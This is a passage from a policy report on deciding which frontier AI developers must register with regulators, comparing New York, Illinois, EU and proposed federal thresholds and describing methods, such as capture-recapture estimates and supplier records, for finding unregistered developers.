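In June 2023, a regulator following this procedure would have started with the 26 companies flagged by money, training runs or founders. Writing to each would have reached 9 of the 12 developers on the training-compute list and 4 of the 7 on the capability list. Netflix and Uber could have ruled themselves out in one sentence. The regulator would then have needed chip and cloud records for perhaps a dozen companies, which even a small office could manage.

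Repeating the screen on 1 March 2024, with the same cut-offs, would have added three of the five developers that the first screen missed. The founders indicator would have flagged xAI, and the money indicator would have flagged Moonshot and Zhipu. In October 2023, three months before it released its first model above 10^25 FLOP, Zhipu announced that it had raised more than 2.5 billion yuan (about $340 million) that year. The second screen would still have missed DeepSeek and Aramco, which had neither outside investors nor founders from the leading laboratories. The regulator might have found DeepSeek by reading papers, but to find Aramco it would probably have needed the chip sellers' records from the start.

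## Writing the rule that decides who must register

A duty to register needs a rule that a company can apply to itself and that a court will enforce, whereas a screen can use rough cut-offs because the only consequence of being flagged is a letter. Hadfield (2026) reported in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the United States had no registration scheme specifically for AI, although China already had them for algorithms and chatbots. New York's RAISE Act will introduce such a scheme on 1 January 2027.

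### New York's two conditions

New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets out who must register under the Act. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is "large", and must register, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting compute from pre-training to those stages. The developer itself must also have used, or intend to use, that much compute. A bank that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the rule, whatever its revenue.

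Counting affiliates' revenue can decide whether a company is in scope. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but xAI's own revenue for 2024 was probably well below $500 million. Elon Musk also controlled X, whose revenue alone exceeded that. If the Act had been in force, counting X's revenue would have made xAI a large frontier developer.

The Act covers only non-governmental organisations, so a state laboratory would not have to register. It is less clear how New York would treat a state-controlled company such as Aramco, but this will matter only if Aramco trains a model roughly ten times as large as Metabrain.

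The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what goes into the filing. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, so a widely held company such as NVIDIA would name nobody. This leaves out little information, because the SEC already publishes the names of shareholders with more than 5% of a listed company. Companies must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes hands or the reported details change materially.

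A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for OpenAI, but large enough for a company's lawyers to take seriously.

### Developers that meet only one condition

The revenue condition leaves out Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $7 billion by late August 2026 but had no product on sale. If it began a training run above 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a report before releasing the model and tell New York about serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but would not have to register. If it kept the model for internal use, the state might not hear from it until after such an incident.

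The compute condition leaves out DeepSeek and, almost certainly, Moonshot. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about a tenth of the required compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training it would have needed

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times (104 \times 10^{9})} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

or 160 trillion, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for any of its V4 models. If Moonshot used 45 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash, K3's post-training would have to have been more than twice the size of its pre-training to make up the difference.

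Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so the two companies' location doesn't exempt them. The compute condition alone misses at least three of the seven developers on the November 2025 capability list, and requiring a second condition as well can't reduce that number.

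Using last year's revenue also delays registration. Suppose a start-up begins a 10^26 FLOP run in February 2027, releases the model in June and earns $600 million by December. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, 11 months after it began training and half a year after the launch.

### California, Illinois and the EU

Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds that the state laws' triggers now match. California's SB 53 uses the same two numbers to decide who must publish a safety framework and meet its other strict duties, but it does not create a register. New York's law originally had a further condition, $100 million in computing costs, and also covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions.

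Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists registration with state regulators among the law's duties, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that Illinois also counts affiliates' revenue. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year, which no other state requires.

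The EU's AI Act classifies models instead of companies and does not consider revenue. Under Article 51, which Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Inflection-2, which only just passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and is now far behind the best models, would be a good candidate for this exception.

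The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. This power is meant for models like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute is 3% below the threshold. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

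The EU can therefore add developers that its threshold misses and remove those it wrongly covers, whereas New York's rule cannot add DeepSeek or remove a developer whose large model performs poorly. But the EU's approach needs officials who can test models and defend their conclusions, and it makes it harder for developers near the threshold to predict whether they will be covered.

### The federal bills

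The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed federal trigger. Six House members from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The introduced text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps the states' compute threshold but changes the financial test. Over the previous 36 months, a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending fall into a higher tier and face continuous outside assessment.

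$1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. The bill counts money paid or owed regardless of how the accounts treat it, so a chip purchase counts in full at once even if the accounts spread it over several years.

Safe Superintelligence could spend several billion dollars and still not have to register federally, because the requirement applies only to developers that also have $50 million in revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier version, the draft Great American AI Act, applied the revenue condition to every frontier developer, so a laboratory without revenue would have been exempt from even the basic duties.

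Developers would renew their registration every year, the Commerce Department would publish their names, and any developer that failed to file would pay $10,000 a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that the July version of the bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own frontier-safety duties, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would no longer override stronger state laws. A developer might then have to register with the federal government, New York and Illinois.

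Other proposals are simpler or less complete. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require testing above a compute threshold. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department decide which models to cover, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The SAFE AI Act is still being drafted; its sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

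*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses a spending threshold instead of a revenue threshold. It would cover anyone who has begun a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

| Rule | Compute condition | Financial condition | Start-up with no revenue begins a 10^26 FLOP run | DeepSeek, judged on V4-Pro |
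|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (same numbers in California and Illinois) | above 10^26 FLOP | revenue above $500 million in the previous year | outside | outside |
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 FLOP | none | covered if it plans to offer the model in the EU | outside unless the Commission designates V4-Pro |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | above 10^26 FLOP | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | outside | outside |
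| Americans for Responsible Innovation | at least 10^26 FLOP | at least $100 million spent on training in the past year | covered once it has spent $100 million | outside |

### What a fuller register would contain

Officials will learn from New York's register whom to call, but almost nothing about the models. The academic proposals would collect much more. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to give a secure government office confidential descriptions of each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. McKernon and colleagues would add the model's architecture, the hardware used to develop it, security measures, test results and any monitoring after release. Developers would check their entries twice a year. To limit the paperwork, they could group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable.

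Hadfield and colleagues suggested a threshold at or slightly above GPT-4, then the most capable model. Hadfield later explained that they chose it because governments knew little about more capable models, not because they thought danger began there. That is a good principle for a register meant to inform officials, and it would also justify raising the threshold as officials learn more. But compute is a poor guide to what governments don't know, because officials may know less about a small model from a secretive laboratory than about a huge one from Google.

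To help enforce registration, both proposals would require commercial buyers to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check that a new employee has permission to work. Hadfield adds that officials could then quickly halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. These measures would put real pressure on a foreign developer that wanted American customers, but none on a laboratory that sells nothing. Both proposals envisage registration before release, so they would also miss such a laboratory for as long as it did not release its models.

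McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover. At 1%, for example, OpenAI would have owed about $131 million on its 2025 revenue, while Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue, would have owed nothing. A year of New York's daily fines would come to $365,000.

### Letting companies declare themselves

New York and the FRONTIER Act both expect a developer to work out that it qualifies and declare itself. The EU's rules for online platforms combine declaration with designation. Platforms publish their own user numbers, and the Commission then designates those that reach 45 million users as "very large".

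Some companies' figures were wrong or open to dispute. Pornhub reported 33 million users in 2023, but the Commission investigated and designated it that December. The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million, then argued in court that only about 30 million should count, because many of its customers saw only goods that Zalando sold itself. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. Zalando could not separate the people who had seen other sellers' products from those who hadn't, so the Commission could count them all.

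The same approach would suit training compute. A developer claiming that some of its chip-hours went to exempt work would have to show which ones, or else count them all. Without such a rule, a developer at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could describe a tenth of the total as safety research and stay off the register.

Courts can also overturn designations. In 2014 a council of US financial regulators designated the insurer MetLife as important enough to threaten the financial system, which would have brought it under Federal Reserve supervision. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2016 because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into difficulty, as its own guidance required, and had ignored the cost of designation. An AI regulator with a power like the EU's would need to write down its criteria and follow them. A developer would also have less reason to sue if registration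 brought few duties.

### Numbers that officials can change

Models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold become more capable every year as training methods improve, so officials need to be able to lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years and take such improvements into account, but the department could only raise them. If officials concluded that 10^26 FLOP had become too high, they would have to ask Congress to lower it.

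American bank regulation shows why raising thresholds can be risky. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. Bad management was the immediate cause, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the lighter approach had made supervision less effective.

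Only the legislature can change New York's threshold, by amending the Act, though the state's new office can recommend amendments from January 2028. According to Maldonado, California requires only an annual reassessment. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold itself through secondary legislation.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a compromise in which lawmakers write a general definition and an agency fills in and updates the details. Agencies can act faster than lawmakers and often know more about the technology. But their rules are easier to challenge in court, especially since 2024. That year, the US Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

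The method for counting compute needs the same legal backing as the threshold. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. A law that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but relies on informal guidance to define what counts towards it could face a similar challenge.

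### When the duty begins

In New York, a company comes into scope because of a model it has developed, and the state then registers the company. This works well for contacting developers, because one filing covers all of a developer's models, but it gives less warning than a trigger based on planned spending.

In New York, a developer that already meets the revenue threshold must file as soon as it begins a qualifying training run. The FRONTIER Act also covers runs that have begun, but gives a developer 90 days to register after it first qualifies. With 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33 days, so a developer could finish training, and perhaps release the model, before its registration was due.

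A rule could instead require developers to register once they have booked chips for a qualifying run. Some would later cancel the run, so the register would include a few companies that never trained a large model, but these could withdraw. It would be harder to prove what a developer intended, since it can always say that it booked the chips for several smaller runs.

When officials measure a company also matters. Regulators score the world's largest banks on their size, complexity and links to other banks, and those with high scores must hold more capital. The scores have relied heavily on year-end figures, and economists at the European Central Bank found in 2019 that banks cut back some activities at the end of the year to lower their scores. Revenue over a calendar year is harder to manipulate than a balance on one day, though a company just above $500 million could still delay a large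 contract until January. The FRONTIER Act's test would be even harder to avoid, because it covers three years, with a new period starting each month.

### How wide the rule should be

Maldonado argues that a broad rule would make developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk pay for audits, reports and risk frameworks, and would spread regulators' attention over many ordinary systems. More than 200 models are likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so a threshold meant to cover only a handful will become broad even if nobody changes it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that an unclear definition leads cautious companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident.

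These costs come mostly from the other duties attached to registration. In New York, a large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, and in Illinois it must pay for the annual audit. The same definition decides who must register and who has these other duties, so legislators who widened it to complete the register would also impose those duties on every company they added.

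Of the conditions that narrow the rule, the revenue condition is the hardest to justify. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, so a company that can afford one can also afford to register. The condition now spares hardly any small businesses from registering, but it exempts well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell. It may become more useful if cheaper chips let ordinary start-ups afford such runs. A spending condition like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would protect those start-ups without exempting a laboratory that has billions of dollars.

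Dropping the revenue condition wouldn't make the rule cover DeepSeek. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, might have covered it. That version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also to any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. V4-Pro would very probably have qualified. But a fixed standard of performance becomes easier to meet every year, and would eventually cover university groups that fine-tune open models. The final version instead covered only models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train.

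A better solution is to give the register a separate, broader threshold without changing who has the expensive duties. Anybody who began a run above 10^25 FLOP would file a short statement, whatever their revenue, and officials could add a developer below that threshold if they had evidence that its models were close to the frontier. Only 12 known developers had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so a small office could handle the filings even if that number has since grown several-fold. V4-Pro's pre-training would still not require DeepSeek to file, so officials would have to add the company themselves.

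## Finding unregistered organisations and keeping the list current

A register contains only the developers that filed and any that officials added, so it can't show how many are missing. An office can estimate that number by compiling a second list independently and checking how much the two overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many of the next catch are already marked.

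Suppose the register names 20 organisations, a second list names 15, and 12 are on both. The register therefore has 12 of the second list's 15 names, or 80%. If it also has 80% of all capable organisations, the total is

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25$$

The two lists together name 23 organisations, so about two are missing. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) calls this formula the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 21 to 29, so between zero and six organisations could be missing.

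Both lists must also cover the same kind of organisation. The two reference lists for 2025 have 12 and 7 members and share 4, which would imply 21 capable developers. But the lists are based on different definitions of "capable", which alone could explain much of the low overlap. False positives also distort the result, so officials should confirm that each organisation qualifies before comparing the lists.

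### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that being on one list makes an organisation no more likely to be on the other. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes two ways this assumption can fail. The compilers may share information, for instance by starting from the same database. Or some cases may be easier to find than others, so that two compilers who share nothing still find the same conspicuous ones.

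The second problem can hide most of the missing organisations. Suppose there are 30 capable organisations, and each of the two lists includes 90% of the 20 famous ones but only 20% of the 10 obscure ones. Each list then has 20 names, and on average 16.6 of them appear on both. The estimated total is about 24, and the two lists together contain about 23, so hardly any organisations seem to be missing, although nearly seven are.

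*On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that this bias disappears if only one list favours the easy cases. If the second list included two-thirds of both the famous and the obscure organisations, the lists would share 13.3 names and the estimate would be the correct 30. The second list should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on fame, such as a random sample of chip sellers' orders.

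The mid-2023 screen provides a test because the right answer is known. The training-compute list has 12 developers, and any two indicators can serve as two lists.

| Pair of indicators | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Found in total | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and training runs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Training runs and founders | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
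| Money and founders | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Publications and founders | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Every estimate is too low, and the first pair suggests that nobody is missing. An office can allow for this by showing how the answer changes with the strength of the dependence:

$$\text{missing} = \psi \times \frac{\text{only on the first list} \times \text{only on the second}}{\text{on both}}$$

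Here *ψ* is 1 if the lists are independent, and 5 if an organisation on the first list has five times the odds of being on the second as one that isn't. In the opening example, 8 organisations are only on the register and 3 are only on the second list, so 2 are missing from both if *ψ* is 1, and 10 if it is 5. The two lists alone can't show which value is right. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) applies the method to organisations with job vacancies, and corrects for dependence only by making further assumptions about it.

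Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If the people compiling the second list skip organisations that have already registered, the overlap shrinks and the office will greatly overestimate how many are missing.

Capture-recapture may miss secret programmes. It estimates how many organisations both lists missed by chance, but a laboratory that publishes nothing and buys chips through a front company may have had no chance of appearing on either. The supply of chips gives a very loose upper limit on the number of such programmes. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner. If all were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for at most 27 clusters of 37,000 chips, the size needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months.

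### Where to look

Hidden developers still have to buy equipment, so suppliers are the best place to start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking chip sellers, cloud companies and also the makers of a data centre's other specialised components, whose documents could reveal a site that no chip seller reported.

Staff may know about a project that suppliers don't recognise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The same share of a year of New York's daily fines would be $36,500 to $109,500. That is probably too little for a well-paid researcher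 to risk a career, so anonymity and protection from retaliation may matter more.

Tax authorities hold payroll records and claims for research tax credits, which could reveal a company with 100 highly paid engineers and no product. US tax returns are confidential unless a statute allows their disclosure, so lawmakers would have to authorise this use. Procurement notices are more useful for finding state laboratories, which have no investors and may pay no tax, but governments often keep defence contracts secret.

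Once the office has an organisation's name, it can send a formal request for information. It could ask how many chips the organisation can use, how large its biggest recent training run was, and whether it plans a larger one. Scher suggests requiring signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions, which would make a false answer harder to coordinate.

Inspection is the most expensive step. According to McKernon and colleagues, US officials already inspect laboratories that register to handle dangerous pathogens, to confirm what the laboratories disclosed. Unregistered sites are harder to inspect because inspectors must first find them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that one satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. It could also miss a site with 3,700 H100s, which draw only about 5 megawatts.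 Electricity records can help because data centres use power at a steady rate day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses do too.

Strong inspection powers may also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever demanded one. An AI office would probably learn more from a few routine visits every year than from a power it was reluctant to use.

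### How nuclear inspectors set a detection target

No office can be sure of finding every unregistered organisation, so it has to decide how large a chance of missing one it will accept. The IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has used explicit targets for decades. In 1977 its advisers proposed figures for how much material matters, how quickly and how reliably inspectors should detect a loss, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The advisers called these figures provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

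By 2001 the IAEA's glossary set a target of detecting the loss of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of such material in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within one year. The required probability of detection at the "high" level was 90%, so even the strictest target allowed a 10% chance of missing a diversion.

A higher chance of catching a liar costs much more. Suppose 100 companies tell an AI office that they don't need to register, 5 of them are lying, and a proper check always uncovers a lie. Checking 5 companies at random gives a 23% chance of catching at least one liar. Raising that chance to 90% takes 37 checks. At the $20,000 per check assumed earlier, the cost rises from $100,000 to $740,000.

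Those 37 checks would still catch fewer than two of the five liars on average. Catching at least one is a sensible goal in nuclear inspection, where one falsified item can expose the whole diversion. But a register needs every name, and to have a 90% chance of catching any particular liar, the office would have to check 90 of the 100 companies.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39% of the IAEA's regular operating budget. That is about €900,000 for each of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, though the effort is spread very unevenly among them. The IAEA's rules limit routine inspection of a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year, while the limit for a plant handling plutonium is at least 450.

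These targets work best at sites that a country has declared. Iraq's secret weapons programme went undetected until the early 1990s, which led the agency to look harder for undeclared sites. Listner, Canty and colleagues say in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that inspectors with every measure in place miss 10% of violations at declared sites, but that there was no accepted way to calculate the rate for undeclared ones. The simplest of their four suggestions is to assume the same 10%, though they admit this is almost impossible to verify. Another is to count past successes and failures, but few cases are known.

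They also suggest combining the error rates of each stage: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on information. If each stage independently loses 5% of cases, the process misses about 23% overall. An AI office could audit itself this way, for example by checking how many supplier reports nobody followed up.

The acceptable miss rate also depends on the penalty. In Listner and colleagues' model, a violator compares the gain from escaping detection with the loss from being caught. Ignoring false alarms, hiding stops being worthwhile when

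$$\text{chance of detection} > \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}}$$

If staying off the register saves a developer $1 million and being caught costs it $365,000, the office needs a detection rate above 73% to deter evasion. If being caught costs ten times as much, 22% is enough. A government can therefore spend less on searching if it raises the penalty, although this won't help against a developer that is unaware of the rule.

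The IAEA now varies its inspection effort by country. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that inspectors identify the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, estimate how long each would take, and concentrate on the faster ones. An AI office could similarly watch a company that already has both chips and researchers more closely than one that has only money.

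Verification targets are of little use without access, even when inspectors know exactly what they want to check. The IAEA (2026) reports that in late July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, it reminded Iran that verification of the country's highly enriched uranium, which the agency couldn't carry out, was already overdue under the one-month goal.

### Events that should prompt a review

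An annual search would miss changes that make an organisation capable within weeks. The office should therefore review an organisation whenever certain events occur.

| Event | What officials should check | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| A contract for at least 3,700 H100-equivalents | Who will use the chips, and for what | Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 in 2026 |
| A merger or change of owner | Which company must file, and who its affiliates are | xAI's purchase of X in 2025 |
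| Senior researchers found a company | Whether it plans to train large models | Safe Superintelligence in 2024 |
| A developer loses its main researchers | Whether it is still capable | Inflection in 2024 |
| An unexpectedly good benchmark result | Whether the developer trained the model itself, and how | DeepSeek's coding model in June 2024 |

The IAEA's idea of detection time helps set the deadlines. A cluster of 3,700 H100s takes about 90 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so an office that reads new contracts every month would usually have about two months left to act. A cluster of 37,000 takes only nine days, so suppliers would have to notify the office of contracts that large before delivering the chips.

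The indicators also need regular review. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so officials should reconsider a compute cut-off at least every six months. Checking the other error rates once a year is enough. The office would update its reference list and check which new members it had flagged a year earlier. With only 12 developers on the list, one more miss raises the miss rate by eight percentage points, so officials should look at several years together before dropping an indicator.

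The office that keeps the list should also check a few unflagged organisations at random. If it checks 60 and finds none that are capable, the 95% upper limit on the capable share is about 3 divided by 60, or 5%. Among 950 unflagged organisations, as many as 47 could still be capable. A small office can therefore use random checks to detect a bad screen, but it can't do enough of them to prove that a screen is good.

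### When organisations respond to the indicator

Once an indicator carries legal consequences, organisations have a reason to change it. A measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, noticeably more firms have 49 employees than 50. AI developers might similarly stop training runs just below a compute threshold, and an office could look for an unusual cluster of runs there. A single model just below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, doesn't prove that its developer was avoiding the threshold.

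Some indicators are much easier to manipulate than others. A developer that trains with less compute usually gets a worse model, and one that cuts its research budget falls behind. But a developer loses almost nothing by deleting a career profile, leaving the number of training tokens out of a paper or not submitting a model to a leaderboard. Legal duties should therefore depend on compute or spending, and the office should use profiles, papers and voluntary test results only to decide whom to contact. It can keep the details of that screening private, but the rule that creates the duty has to be public so that companies can follow it.

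Companies might also try to get onto the register. A start-up could tell investors that the government lists it as a frontier developer, even if it is years behind. Officials should therefore check voluntary filings and state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

### How a wrongly listed organisation gets off

Officials who add an organisation to the register should send it the evidence and give it a chance to reply before they publish its name. This takes little time, because being listed doesn't stop the organisation from doing anything. If it objects, someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should answer within a fixed period, such as 30 days. Most simple mistakes, such as confusing two companies with similar names, should take much less time to resolve.

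The default rule determines whether an organisation stays listed when officials disagree or do nothing. The committee that runs the US Entity List can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed. On the United Nations' sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, a name comes off 60 days after an independent ombudsperson recommends removal, unless the sanctions committee's members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The UN approach suits an AI register better, because wrongly removing a developer does limited harm if the office keeps watching it.

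When the office removes an organisation from the register, it should record whether the listing was wrong or the organisation had fallen behind. Only wrong listings count as false alarms. Inflection would count as having fallen behind, and officials should look at it again if it signed a large chip contract. The office also needs to send corrections to anyone who copied the register, since an old copy can keep causing trouble long after the official list is corrected.

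### A year's work for a small office

The routine below would suit an office with a few staff. At the invented prices used earlier, looking up 1,000 organisations and properly checking 20 would cost $600,000 a year, excluding the office's other work.

| When | Task |
|---|---|
| Every month | Read new chip contracts, funding announcements, company registrations and benchmark results, and open reviews |
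| January | Ask somebody who hasn't seen the register to compile a second list from different sources |
| February | Confirm the names, compare the lists and estimate how many organisations are missing |
| March and April | Write to unregistered organisations on the second list, and ask suppliers about any that don't reply |
| May to September | Check about 20 organisations, including a few unflagged ones chosen at random |
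| October | Update the reference list, recalculate each indicator's error rates and adjust the screen |
| November | Review developers that may have fallen behind, and look for patterns in the year's appeals |
| December | Publish the number of registered developers, the estimated number missing and any recommended changes to the rule |

The clearest sign that the list is failing is that the office first hears about a capable developer when that developer releases a model. One case in a year may be bad luck, but two or three would mean the screen isn't giving enough warning. Officials should also worry if suppliers or whistleblowers keep naming organisations that are on neither list.

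Some results that look reassuring can be signs that the register is incomplete or out of date. If the second list matches the register exactly, its compiler may have used the same sources. If no organisation has left the register for two years, officials may have stopped checking which ones still belong on it. If every registered developer is well known, the office has probably found only the companies it already knew about.
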